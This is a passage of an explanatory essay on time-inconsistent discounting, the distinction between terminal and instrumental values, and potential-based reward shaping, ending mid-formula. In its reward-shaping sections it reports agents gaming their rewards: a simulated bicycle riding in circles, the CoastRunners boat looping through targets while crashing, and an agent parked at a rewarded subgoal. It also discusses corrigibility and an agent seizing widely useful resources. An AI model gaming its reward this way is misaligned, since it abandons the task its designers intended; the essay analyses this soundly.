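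Each person alone would make the same choice in both cases. The choice based on the sum reverses because Constantine's part of the sum shrinks faster than Patience's. One day's delay multiplies the pair's total by 0.65 at first, then by about 0.68, and eventually by almost 0.8, which is Patience's discount factor. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum behaves this way if at least two members with positive weights have different discount factors. For a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward after t periods is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, and psychologists often observe it in individuals.

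Jackson and Yariv suggest that a single person may also be a collection of motives with different discount rates, which would explain why people break their resolutions. They prove that any way of combining members' preferences that is time consistent and respects unanimous preferences must follow one member's preferences alone. In their laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three quarters of those choosing were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

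Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that this definition of consistency is too strict. It requires both stationarity (Koopmans's condition that delaying two programmes equally doesn't change their ranking) and time invariance (the group ranks possible futures the same way whatever the date). A group can give up both and still carry out its plans, as long as each member's weight shrinks in line with that member's own discount factor. Pitis later used this rule. Millner and Heal also object that the experiment involved only one-off choices, such as 105 now or 160 a period later, and then the same choice with both amounts delayed by another period. To test whether people stick to a plan, an experimenter would have to let the first period pass and ask them again.

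To defend changing weights, they describe identical twins who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner divides the money equally between them. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her share. A planner with fixed weights would now give Ada some of Bertha's savings to make their amounts equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, and a planner whose weights followed the shrinking rule would leave her savings alone.

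The example is persuasive partly because Ada has already enjoyed her share, but the rule would reduce her weight even if she hadn't. If a court had frozen the whole inheritance for ten years, the rule would still favour Bertha when the money was released, although Ada had spent nothing. A planner who wanted to respond to what each twin had received would also have to keep a record of it.

Millner and Heal accept that fixed weights may better describe decisions by successive groups of people. When a country decides each year how much oil to extract, its current citizens have no obvious reason to give the impatient among them less influence because of a plan their predecessors made. A tutoring system that serves one student for five years is more like the planner with the twins, and one whose aims are set by each new school board is more like the country.

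### Using one discount factor for every aim

The simplest remedy is to give every objective the same discount factor. Fixed weights then work, and by Millner and Heal's argument, a weighted sum can be both time consistent and time invariant only if the discount factors are equal. Pitis notes that researchers who combine reward functions have often assumed equal discount factors without justification.

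In the procrastination example, this makes the agent consistent but changes its preferences. If play and work both have a discount factor of 0.9, playing forever is worth 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 and working forever is worth 3. The agent still plays every day, but now it plans to. The designer could lower the daily reward for play to 0.1, so that playing forever is again worth 1.00, but then the agent would always work. With a common discount factor, the comparison between work and play is the same every day, so no choice of rewards makes playing once and then working better than both always playing and always working.

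Whether this matters depends on what the discount factors represent. If they represent the chance that the whole process will end, every objective should have the same one, because all the objectives would end together. But if the people whose aims the agent serves care about the future to different degrees, a common factor overrides some of their preferences. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" rate of time preference that would justify overriding them, but doesn't propose one.

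### Binding commitment

The agent could also commit itself on the first day to play once and then work, which achieves the full value of 3.20 by the first day's standards. A student might make this kind of commitment by paying in advance for non-refundable lessons. Pitis's changing weights have the same effect without a binding commitment, because the agent still prefers the original plan when the time comes to follow it.

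Commitment is risky if circumstances change. Allowing for every illness, change of career or new school would mean planning a whole life, which Savage thought impossible. A shorter commitment avoids some of this risk and still captures most of the benefit. Playing once and then working for 30 days is worth about 3.09 on the first day, even if nothing afterwards has any value, compared with 3.00 for working forever. But an agent that makes a new commitment whenever the old one runs out will play at the start of each one. That is harmless in this example, though it might not be if each new start allowed a serious lapse.

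### Putting one outcome before another

A designer who can't find suitable weights might rank the objectives instead and consider a lower one only when the higher ones are satisfied. *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes* (Duke, Laber and colleagues, 2024) develops such a method for medical treatment in several stages. Its example is a trial of online programmes to prevent HIV and other sexually transmitted infections among adolescent men who have sex with men. The researchers cared most about whether participants had condomless sex with casual partners, then about HIV testing, and then about their confidence in using condoms.

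Duke and colleagues argue that clinical experts find it hard to turn such a ranking into weights, and nearly impossible to predict how the weights will affect the recommended treatment. Setting minimum levels for the less important outcomes has similar problems. In their trial, this method could favour unsafe behaviour with high enough confidence over no unsafe behaviour at all.

Their method sets a threshold for each outcome, below which a difference is too small to matter clinically. It first keeps the treatment strategies whose average result on the most important outcome is within the threshold of the best available. It then keeps those that are also close enough to the best on the next outcome, and so on down the list. If no remaining strategy is close enough on some outcome, the method chooses the remaining strategy that does best on it. If any strategies pass every test, it chooses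 the one among them that does best on the most important outcome. Any strategy that does significantly better than the chosen one on an outcome the method has considered must do significantly worse on a more important one.

Thresholds for ignoring small differences can make preferences circular when strategies are compared in pairs. Suppose three strategies score 0, 4 and 8 on the main outcome, and differences of 5 or less don't count. On the second outcome, the first strategy is best and the third is worst. The first then beats the second, and the second beats the third, both on the second outcome, but the third beats the first on the main outcome. Duke and colleagues make a similar criticism of the "win ratio", a common way of comparing treatments by ranked outcomes. Their method avoids circular preferences by measuring every strategy against the best available result instead of against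 each rival in turn.

Strict priority does solve the procrastination problem if work comes first and there is no threshold. The agent works every day, and play only breaks ties. But then work determines almost every choice, and strict priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, since no amount of play can make up for even a tiny chance of losing a day's work.

A threshold brings the problem back. Suppose the agent ignores any loss of up to 0.3 in the total value of work. Playing today reduces that value by exactly 0.3, so the agent can play today and then work forever. If it applies the same rule tomorrow with a new allowance of 0.3, it will play again. Duke and colleagues' method, as they define it, avoids this fault because it chooses a whole strategy from the patient's initial information and then follows it. A clinic that recalculated the strategy at every visit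 would lose that protection.

### Learning values at several discount rates

An agent can put off deciding how to combine horizons by learning a separate value for each discount factor. This preserves information that a single value loses. With a discount factor of 0.6, a reward of 10 in two steps and a reward of 6 in one step are both worth 3.6. With a factor of 0.9, they are worth 8.1 and 5.4. An agent that knows a reward's value under both factors can work out its size and when it will come.

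Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, simulated agents on a track of 15 states, where the size and timing of the reward varied between episodes. Each agent learned the value of a starting cue with one, two or three different discount factors, and a neural network then used those values to estimate properties of the reward. Only with more than one discount factor could the network reliably estimate when the reward would arrive regardless of its size, or the reward's hyperbolically discounted value.

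The researchers then looked for the same arrangement in mice by recording dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists believe signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Eight mice learned that four odours predicted water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. In the 50 neurons that met the criteria for analysis, the response to an odour generally fell as the delay grew, but the rate varied widely between neurons. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

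In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received a reward at the end. The 90 neurons recorded in this task had an average discount factor of 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.23. The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and those with higher discount factors in one task tended to have higher ones in the other. This suggests that a neuron's discount factor is at least partly a property of the neuron itself. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* provides supporting evidence from rats, in which dopamine signals in three parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, had different time horizons.

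Exponential discounting fitted the individual mouse neurons better than hyperbolic discounting did. An animal could therefore discount hyperbolically even if none of its neurons did, just as Jackson and Yariv's group does when every member is time-consistent. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already presented a model in which many small exponential discounters together produced hyperbolic behaviour.

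None of this shows how a brain combines the values when it has to act. The mice never chose between an earlier and a later reward, and their neurons' discount factors didn't correlate with how they licked in anticipation of the water. Each task also involved only one good, whereas Pitis's agent has two. An artificial agent with separate values for work and play could apply Pitis's changing weights to them, but if it just added the two values afresh each day, it would still never start work.

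## What makes a value terminal or instrumental

Pitis's procrastinating agent receives a reward for every day of work, as though work were worth having for its own sake. But many people work mainly for the pay. To avoid double counting, a designer serving them should reward whatever they want the pay for and leave out the work itself. The designer therefore has to know which things a person wants as ends. A headache pill is clearly a means, but philosophers have found it hard to say what distinguishes ends from means in general.

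### Ends, means and sources of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives "in itself" and "for its own sake" as alternative descriptions of intrinsic value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, argued that the two phrases belong to different distinctions. The first is between valuing something as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means to something else. The second is between intrinsically good things, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsically good things, which get their value from another source. On this view, the opposite of "instrumental" is "final" (or "terminal") rather than "intrinsic".

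Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one wouldn't accept a warmer plastic parka instead, so they don't want the coat only for warmth. She concludes that people can value such things partly for their own sake, but on condition that they are useful. Similarly, a collector who prizes a dress because Princess Diana owned it wouldn't accept an identical dress from the same shop. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) makes the general claim that "There are final values that are not intrinsic", and notes that the traditional view did not distinguish final from intrinsic value.

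Korsgaard found the same combination in Kant. On her reading, everyone wants happiness as an end, but it is good only in a person with a good will, so its value has a source outside itself. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, agrees that Kant considered happiness only conditionally good, but gives a different explanation. On Korsgaard's reading, a person of good will gives happiness its value by choosing it. Langton thinks Kant's main reason was that only a good person deserves to be happy. On either reading, a designer who rewarded happiness wherever it occurred would misapply Kant's view, because a torturer's enjoyment would count as much as anyone else's.

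Langton also amends the two distinctions. In her example, Rudolph values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values it neither purely for its own sake nor for its effects, so his case doesn't fit a division between ends and means. She therefore reserves "instrumental" for valuing a thing because of its effects, and treats this as only one way of valuing a thing for the sake of something else. She also points out that a thing can be useful when nobody values it, as penicillin could cure infections for thousands of years before anyone knew, and that a miser values money for its own sake although it is good only for what it buys.

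A reward function can represent Rudolph's attitude, but the state has to include more than the ring's physical properties. If a thief swapped the ring for a perfect copy, those properties would stay the same, but the reward should fall.

### Means that are parts of an end

Some things serve an end by being part of it. The philosopher J. L. Ackrill, writing about Aristotle in the 1970s, used the example of golf. Someone buys a club in order to play golf later. Sinking a good putt is also for the sake of the game, but the putt is part of a good round, whereas buying the club helps to bring one about.

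*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post on Korsgaard's paper, adds a distinction among things that people value for their own sake. Some are of ultimate concern, while others only contribute value to something larger. For example, a golfer can enjoy a putt with no thought of any later benefit and still care about it only as part of the round.

The reward and value functions of a Markov decision process don't distinguish the parts of an end from its causes. If a designer subtracts a point for each stroke as the golfer plays it, every putt has its own reward. If the designer instead subtracts the whole score at the end of the round, without discounting, each round's total reward is the same as before, but a putt's value now comes entirely from a later reward, so the putt looks purely instrumental. The golfer's aims are the same in both models, which differ only in when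 the designer subtracts the points.

The same choice arises with the tutoring system. Understanding a chapter is part of understanding the subject, while buying the textbook only helps to cause it. A designer who scored each chapter and then added a score for the whole subject would count the chapters twice.

### Three tests

People have proposed thought experiments to test whether something is an end. Moore's test in *Principia Ethica* was to imagine a world containing only that thing and ask whether it would still be good. A second test is to remove only the consequences a person expects from the thing and ask whether they would still want it. A third is to change what they believe and check whether they still want it. The table applies all three to the same five cases.

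| Case | Good if nothing else existed? | Wanted without later effects? | Wanted after a change of belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin for a sick sister | No | No | No, if it would not cure her |
| The sister's survival | Unclear | Unclear | No, if it would destroy the Earth |
| Rudolph's wedding ring | No | Yes | No, if it were a copy |
| The miser's gold | No | Yes | Yes, even if no shop would take it |
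| A good putt | No | Yes | No, if the round did not count |

Moore's test is about the source of value, so it can mislead anyone who uses it to find out what a person wants. It gives the right answer about the miser's gold, which would be worthless in an empty universe, but the miser still wants the gold as an end. The test also removes the marriage, which puts Rudolph's ring in the same class as the penicillin. The putt can't be isolated, because it needs a course and a game to exist. And if Moore was right about organic unities, a thing's value by itself doesn't show how much it adds to a whole.

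The test of removing the consequences works better for motives. It distinguishes the miser, who would keep his gold on a desert island, from an ordinary saver. But it gives the same result for Rudolph as for a man who loves the ring, because neither wants the ring for its effects. The test also requires a boundary between a thing and its consequences. The sister's survival matters because of the years she will live. If those years count as consequences, removing them leaves her alive for only an instant, which few people would care much about. If they count as part of her survival, the test no longer removes them.

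The third test is the easiest to carry out, since people do change their minds and others can observe the results. However, Rudolph would lose interest in a copy because of a belief about the ring's past, not about its effects. A desire can also outlast the belief that produced it. Someone who took up running to lower their blood pressure, and kept running after learning that it made no difference, may have come to love it or may just not have got round to stopping. In the sister's case, believing that her survival would destroy the Earth would change almost anyone's choice, but it seems wrong to conclude that nobody wants a sister's survival for its own sake.

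### Yudkowsky's account

Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed that case in his 2007 essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. In his main example, a woman has pneumonia and her sibling wants to give her penicillin. The sibling wants this only because of the drug's expected effects, and would fight to keep it away from her if it were going to kill her. But the sibling wants to save her life whether or not anything else follows from it. As a first attempt at a definition, instrumental values are desirable only on condition of their expected consequences, and terminal values are desirable without that condition.

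Yudkowsky objects that if saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her sibling would cry for a while but not give her the penicillin. By the first definition, her life would then be only an instrumental value. He thinks this conflicts with common sense, and attributes the problem to the English word "want", which applies to both the drug and her life.

He therefore replaces English with a decision system that has four elements: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility for each outcome, and a probability of each outcome given each action. The sister's survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. The system assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions. Both are numbers, but Yudkowsky treats them as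 different types, like two kinds of number in a programming language that doesn't convert one into the other.

He uses this to answer the claim that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing he is well. When someone points out that she might die pushing him out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice above the others. The first claim, that the mother cares only about outcomes in her own mind, is about utilities. The reply is about expected utilities. In this system every agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, whatever it cares about, so her choice doesn't show whether she assigned utility to her son's life or to her own feelings.

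The answer to the philosopher is good, but not every decision theory separates the types. In Jeffrey's, "I give her penicillin" and "she survives" are both propositions, with desirabilities of 0.9 and 1 on the same scale. Both desirabilities can change when beliefs change. A proposition's desirability is immune to such changes only if all the ways the proposition could come true are equally good, which is never the case for something as broad as survival. A follower of Jeffrey could still reject the philosopher's argument, but not by calling it a confusion of types.

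Yudkowsky has to include the black hole in the outcomes to account for it. "She recovers and the Earth is destroyed" becomes a single outcome, separate from "she recovers and the Earth survives". Suppose her recovery adds 1 point, the loss of the Earth subtracts 1,000, and her recovery is certain to cause the black hole. A recovery is then worth −999 in total. Giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 × −999 = −899.1, and withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × −999 = −299.7, so the sibling withholds it. Her recovery remains a terminal value in the sense that it still contributes 1 point to the total.

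This description relies on adding separate scores for the sister and the Earth. But the value of her recovery could depend on the rest of the history, as Velleman thinks the value of an early hardship depends on what comes of it. Then there might be no fixed number for her recovery alone. The utility function would still rank whole outcomes, but we couldn't tell from it which parts of them were ends.

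### How instrumental values disappear and return

The penicillin has no utility in the system, which links actions directly to outcomes. Yudkowsky gives the example of throwing a rock to knock an apple out of a tree. In the simple system, the throw is the action and the apple on the ground is the outcome. The system accounts for the rock's flight, the blow to the branch and everything else a person would call means only through the probability that the throw leads to that outcome.

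Instrumental values return when the agent represents how events cause one another. An agent that wants C can look for ways to reach a state B, without tracing every action all the way to C, if B tends to lead to C however it is brought about. Yudkowsky sees instrumental value as only a way to reduce computation, which an agent should discard wherever B doesn't lead to C. For example, a person who wants to drive to a supermarket needs to get into the car, but wouldn't do it by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

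The fixed score of 8 for an exam pass was a shortcut of this sort, and it failed when the system could also achieve a pass by drilling. Yudkowsky would advise recalculating the student's chance of competence for each method.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent that cared only about spreading its genes would not need a separate desire for food to keep from starving, just as drivers don't need to love opening car doors. He also argues that some moral disputes are really disputes about facts, because instrumental values depend on beliefs about cause and effect. Two people who argue about banning guns may both want less crime and disagree only about whether a ban would reduce it. Reducing crime is itself mostly a means to longer and happier lives. One of them may also care about freedom, which might be another end or a means to something else, and Yudkowsky doubts that people can always tell which.

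### Goals with all else equal

*Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) offers a definition that avoids the black-hole objection without assigning any scores. The paper is about computer programs that plan towards goals, such as a hungry monkey's goal of having bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, because the monkey might wait hours for the bananas or slip on a peel, or it might go without and win the state lottery ten years later. The goal therefore can't mean that the monkey prefers every outcome with bananas to every outcome without them.

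On their definition, having bananas is a goal if the monkey likes an outcome with bananas at least as much as the same outcome without them, whatever the rest of the outcome contains. Write γ for the goal and β for everything else. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≽ (not γ, β)

for every β that is possible both with and without it. It is a strict goal if the preference is also strict for at least one β. A sister's survival passes easily. With the fate of the Earth held fixed, the sibling would rather she lived.

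Wellman and Doyle's definition of a goal partly separates ends from means, although they did not design it to. Suppose that competence at a job is all that matters to the people running the tutoring system, and that β includes it. Two outcomes with the same level of competence are then equally good whether or not the student passed the exam, so passing is not a strict goal. It would be a strict goal if the people running the system also valued the pass itself.

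Whether something is a goal depends on how one describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle consider someone who prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. If the features of an outcome are "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain", neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal. Suppose the second feature is replaced with two others, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing a raincoat and not in the rain". Putting on the coat on a dry day now changes both of these too, so all else is not equal. That leaves only the comparison in the rain, where wearing the coat is better, so wearing a raincoat is now a goal.

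Wellman and Doyle prove that this is a general problem. If there is a description under which neither a proposition nor its opposite is a strict goal, then either the agent is indifferent to the proposition under every description, or the proposition is a strict goal under one description and its opposite is a strict goal under another. A goal is more stable if it holds under a description in which every combination of features is possible, because it then remains a goal under every other description. Wellman and Doyle suggest three remedies: building the condition into the goal ("wearing a raincoat if out in the rain"), stating the goal only for outcomes in which the person is out in the rain, or finding a more fundamental feature, such as being dry. Once the description includes dryness, the raincoat matters only for its weight and looks.

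The golfer's putt remains a difficult case. If the score for the round is fixed, a better putt requires a worse stroke elsewhere, so nobody can vary the putt by itself.

### Ends that depend on means

John Dewey doubted that anyone could settle the value of an end before considering the means. In 1939 he used Charles Lamb's story of villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then keep building houses and burning them down to get more. Dewey argued that this would not be absurd if the value of roast pork were independent of what it takes to get it. He also thought that ends and means form a continuum, because ends become means in their turn. Once people reach an end, it is part of the conditions for whatever they do next, and they can judge it by its consequences.

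A defender of terminal values can agree with Dewey that roast pork isn't worth burning down a house. People can want the taste for its own sake, and a utility function over whole histories can still rank the history with roast pork and a burnt house below the one with roast pork and an oven. Dewey's other point is harder to accommodate. People often learn what they care about while working towards something else, and a utility function that a designer fixes in advance can't change to reflect what they learn.

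In the 1990s, Harry Frankfurt argued that final ends are themselves useful because having something to pursue for its own sake makes people's activity meaningful. Without any final ends, they would have nothing worth doing and would be bored. David Schmidtz described a kind of end that people achieve by acquiring other ends. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career may do so by choosing medicine and coming to care about patients for their own sake. The student no longer has the original aim once it is met, but continues to care about patients.

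Neither argument makes the doctor's concern for patients instrumental. Acquiring that concern was useful to the student, but the doctor now wants the patients to recover, and a doctor who treated them only to give life a purpose would not have acquired that end. The arguments do show that one can have reasons for adopting a final end, and why the origin of a desire is a poor test of whether it is terminal.

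### Goals and genes

Richard Ngo, whose essay on coherent behaviour came up earlier, goes further and thinks the distinction itself is confused. He compares it to sorting genes by whether evolution values them for their own sake. There are no terminal genes, Ngo says. Some genes evolved first, later ones came to depend on them, and the early ones are now very hard to replace without breaking everything built on top. Calling plants' chlorophyll genes "terminal" and the rest "instrumental" would still give correct predictions, because the chlorophyll genes hardly ever change and the other genes tend to evolve in ways that help pass the chlorophyll genes on.

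He thinks human goals develop in the same way. Children begin with a few early values and find strategies for satisfying them. Those strategies harden into goals, which lead to further strategies. One could then describe a person by which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal. He also thinks people who believe in the distinction may reshape their goals to fit it. He objects to the idea that agents first gather resources and later spend them on what they value, because he thinks people are also forming their values while they gather resources.

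Several readers defended the distinction. One pointed out that instrumental goals change with beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only because they believe it is healthy is making a mistake if it isn't, and has a reason to stop once they learn this. Someone who likes the taste of chocolate needs no such belief. Another reader found that Ngo's account of how goals form predicted too much, since plenty of people do a job for years without coming to love it, and plenty love something the first time they try it, even though it served no earlier goal. A third described asking herself why she was writing a post, and then why she wanted that, until her only answer was that understanding seemed beautiful. She could have replaced writing with another activity and kept her desire to understand.

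The spinach example shows that terminal and instrumental goals differ at any given time, and Ngo's comparison doesn't remove that difference. But his main claim is about change over time, and the spinach-eater may grow to like spinach. The jobs example is better evidence against him, since it suggests that strategies often don't become terminal goals even after decades of repetition. Ngo answered a related objection by saying that creating a goal always makes it terminal in some sense, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. The reader who raised the jobs example replied that, at least in many small cases, one can work out what to do directly from a goal without creating new ones.

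One defender developed the comparison with a company. The founders hire people, who hire others, and a good company dismisses those who no longer help. Some become hard to dismiss, and eventually the staff may push the founders around. He asked whether the founders would press a button that prevented this and had no downside. If they would, the drift Ngo describes is something an agent would avoid if it could, and more capable agents might have a sharper division between ends and means than people do. Someone who shares Ngo's view could reply that many adults wouldn't want such a button to have protected their childhood values from change.

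### Whether instrumental goals behave differently

In 2025, the AI researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that terminal and instrumental goals differ in more than their place in a chain of means and ends. They imagine a person who wants nothing in the universe except to bake one chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if they ran out to buy missing cocoa powder and the oven melted while they were gone, it would be a disaster. The instrumental goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits, because the person must pursue it without spoiling the other steps in the plan.

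An uncertain future and the presence of other people add more limits on how someone pursues an instrumental goal. A chef whose terminal goal is a restaurant's long-term success doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to avoid wasting ingredients or breaking tools. Other chefs also need to know where the eggs are. A chef who cared only about one cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, but a chef baking it for the restaurant's sake would leave them for the others and perhaps wipe down a counter.

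Wentworth and Lorell noticed that this resembles corrigibility. An artificial agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down and keeps them informed about what it is doing. Wentworth and Lorell suggested building an agent with only instrumental goals. It would avoid interfering with things that are useful for most purposes, so it would mostly stay out of other people's way.

In Yudkowsky's steam shovel, an earlier example of the same behaviour, the driver leaves the car door intact because it matters to the rest of the trip. But in both cases the agent holds back because of its terminal goal and its knowledge of the plan. The person fetching cocoa protects the oven because the cake needs it, and would have no reason to protect a neighbour's oven. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a version of this when they say that their chef might be willing to harm a taxi driver in another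 city. They hope that the most widely useful resources are similar enough across goals that an agent could protect them without knowing anyone's terminal goal.

One critic predicted that such an agent would instead turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, which are useful for almost anything. Wentworth replied that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave the machines available for others to use. The critic accepted that this was a new idea but expected fixed limits to be either too easy to get round or so strict that the agent could hardly act. Another reader pointed out that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which temporarily stops every other chef's work. The chef can justify the closure by the restaurant's long-term success, but an agent without a terminal goal would need some other way to decide when such an interruption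 was justified.

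## Rewarding steps on the way to a goal

Designers often reward an agent for reaching instrumental goals, even when they don't value those goals for their own sake. An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from a reward it never reaches. Suppose a task takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chose at random would succeed about once in a million attempts, and its failures wouldn't show which choices were right. The designer of the tutoring system has a similar problem, because a reward for competence at work arrives only after five years.

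Extra rewards for partial progress give the agent something to learn from much sooner. Researchers call this reward shaping. However, the extra rewards can also change which behaviour is best.

### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. According to their account, which Klassen (2016) quotes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

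OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

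Both agents kept returning to the same places and collecting the same rewards. A designer can prevent this by taking a reward back whenever the agent loses the progress that earned it.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer chooses a function F that gives each state a number, called its potential. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward plus a bonus of

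γ × F(next state) − F(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. This is potential-based shaping, and Ng and his co-authors proved that it leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever function the designer chooses.

To see why, add up the bonuses along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Each bonus counts for γ times as much as it would have one step earlier, so the total is

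(γF(s₁) − F(s₀)) + γ × (γF(s₂) − F(s₁)) + γ² × (γF(s₃) − F(s₂)) + …

The first bracket adds γF(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²F(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿF(sₙ) − F(s₀) remains. If the process goes on forever, γⁿF(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the process ends, the designer can make that term zero by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the bonuses add up to −F(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that policies close to the best therefore remain close to it.

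A plain bonus doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose three states, A, B and C, form a loop, and the agent can also reach the goal from C. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, every other move gives a reward of -1, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to the moves from A to B and from B to C. Alternatively, the designer could give A, B and C potentials of 0, 3 and 6, and the goal a potential of 0.

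| Route | No bonus | Plain bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lap (A, B, C, A) | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| Straight to the goal (A, B, C, goal) | 98 | 104 | 98 |

With the plain bonus, each lap gives a net reward of 3, so an agent that keeps circling for long enough can collect more than it would by reaching the goal. With the potentials, the agent still receives 3 for each of the first two moves, but it loses 6 when it returns from C to A, so each lap loses as much as it did without any bonus.

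The discount factor in the formula matters too. If γ were 0.9 and the designer left it out of the bonus, the discounted bonuses from a lap would total 3 + 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 6 = 0.84 instead of 0.

A plain bonus can also do harm when the system can earn it only once. In the earlier tutoring example, careful teaching was worth 5.5 and drilling past papers 3.8, but drilling gave the student a 0.9 chance of passing the exam, compared with 0.5 for teaching. A bonus of x for a pass raises these values to 5.5 + 0.5x and 3.8 + 0.9x, so the system switches to drilling if x is more than 4.25. If a pass instead has a potential of x, the system gains x when the student passes and loses it when the student goes on to work. Teaching then remains better by 1.7, however large x is.

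Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. A designer who knows more about a particular environment may still be able to use a plain bonus safely. In the exam example, a bonus of 2 for a pass would do no harm.

### Choosing the potentials

The ideal potential for a state is its true value under the best policy. With those potentials, the best action in each state has an expected reward, including the bonus, of exactly 0, and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would hardly need to train the agent, but even a rough estimate of them can help.

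Klassen describes how Ng and his co-authors estimated the values in a task with several subgoals. An agent on a grid had to pick up four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

F = −(5 − n − 0.5) / 5 × t

where n is the number of flags the agent has picked up and t is an estimate of how many steps it would take to reach the goal directly. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag, reaching −10 when the agent has all four. The state includes the number of flags collected, so going back to an old flag earns nothing.

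Potentials are best thought of as first guesses at how useful each state is. Many learning agents estimate the value of each action and revise those estimates with experience. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent whose initial estimates are based on the potentials makes the same revisions throughout training as one that starts without them and receives the bonuses. By adding the bonuses, the designer therefore gives the agent a belief about means, which it can correct, rather than a new end.

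Designers often do without this protection. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have used plain shaping rewards, and that potentials had mostly been tested in grid worlds and other small systems. People may also find it hard to express their advice as a potential for every state.

The theorem also doesn't show that the original reward matches the designer's goal. The boat's score came from the targets, although DeepMind (2020) describes them as shaping rewards that changed the best policy. Adding potentials to that score would therefore have left the boat in the lagoon. The designer would have had to reward finishing the race, then use potentials to reward progress along the course.

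### A small reward for a means

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which a small, plain reward for a useful step produces the worst possible result, although one might expect it to lead the agent along the route a person would take. The example has three states, and the agent can choose to move or stay.

| State | True reward per step | What the agent can do |
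|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Stay, or try to move to the instrumental goal, which works with probability ε |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Only return to the common state |

M is large and ε is small, so the agent waits a long time in the common state after each visit to the terminal goal. The designer wants to maximize the average reward per step over the long run.

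If M = 1,000 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 1,000 − 1 = 999 every 102 steps on average, or about 9.8 per step, the best any policy can do.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 50, instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Average under the mistaken reward |
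|---|---|---|
| Always move | 9.8 | 10.3 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | −1 | 50 |

An agent that maximises the mistaken reward goes to the instrumental goal and stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, which is worse for the designer than if the agent had never left the common state.

With a reward of M/20, the agent gets stuck whenever the average wait in the common state is longer than 19 steps. Making the terminal goal more valuable doesn't help, because M/20 grows along with M. A potential would have prevented this, because without discounting the agent would gain a bonus when it reached the instrumental goal, receive nothing extra for staying, and lose the same amount later.

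Marklund and colleagues call this kind of mistake conflation. The designer's reward, r̂, mixes the true reward r with V, the value of each state under the best policy:

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V

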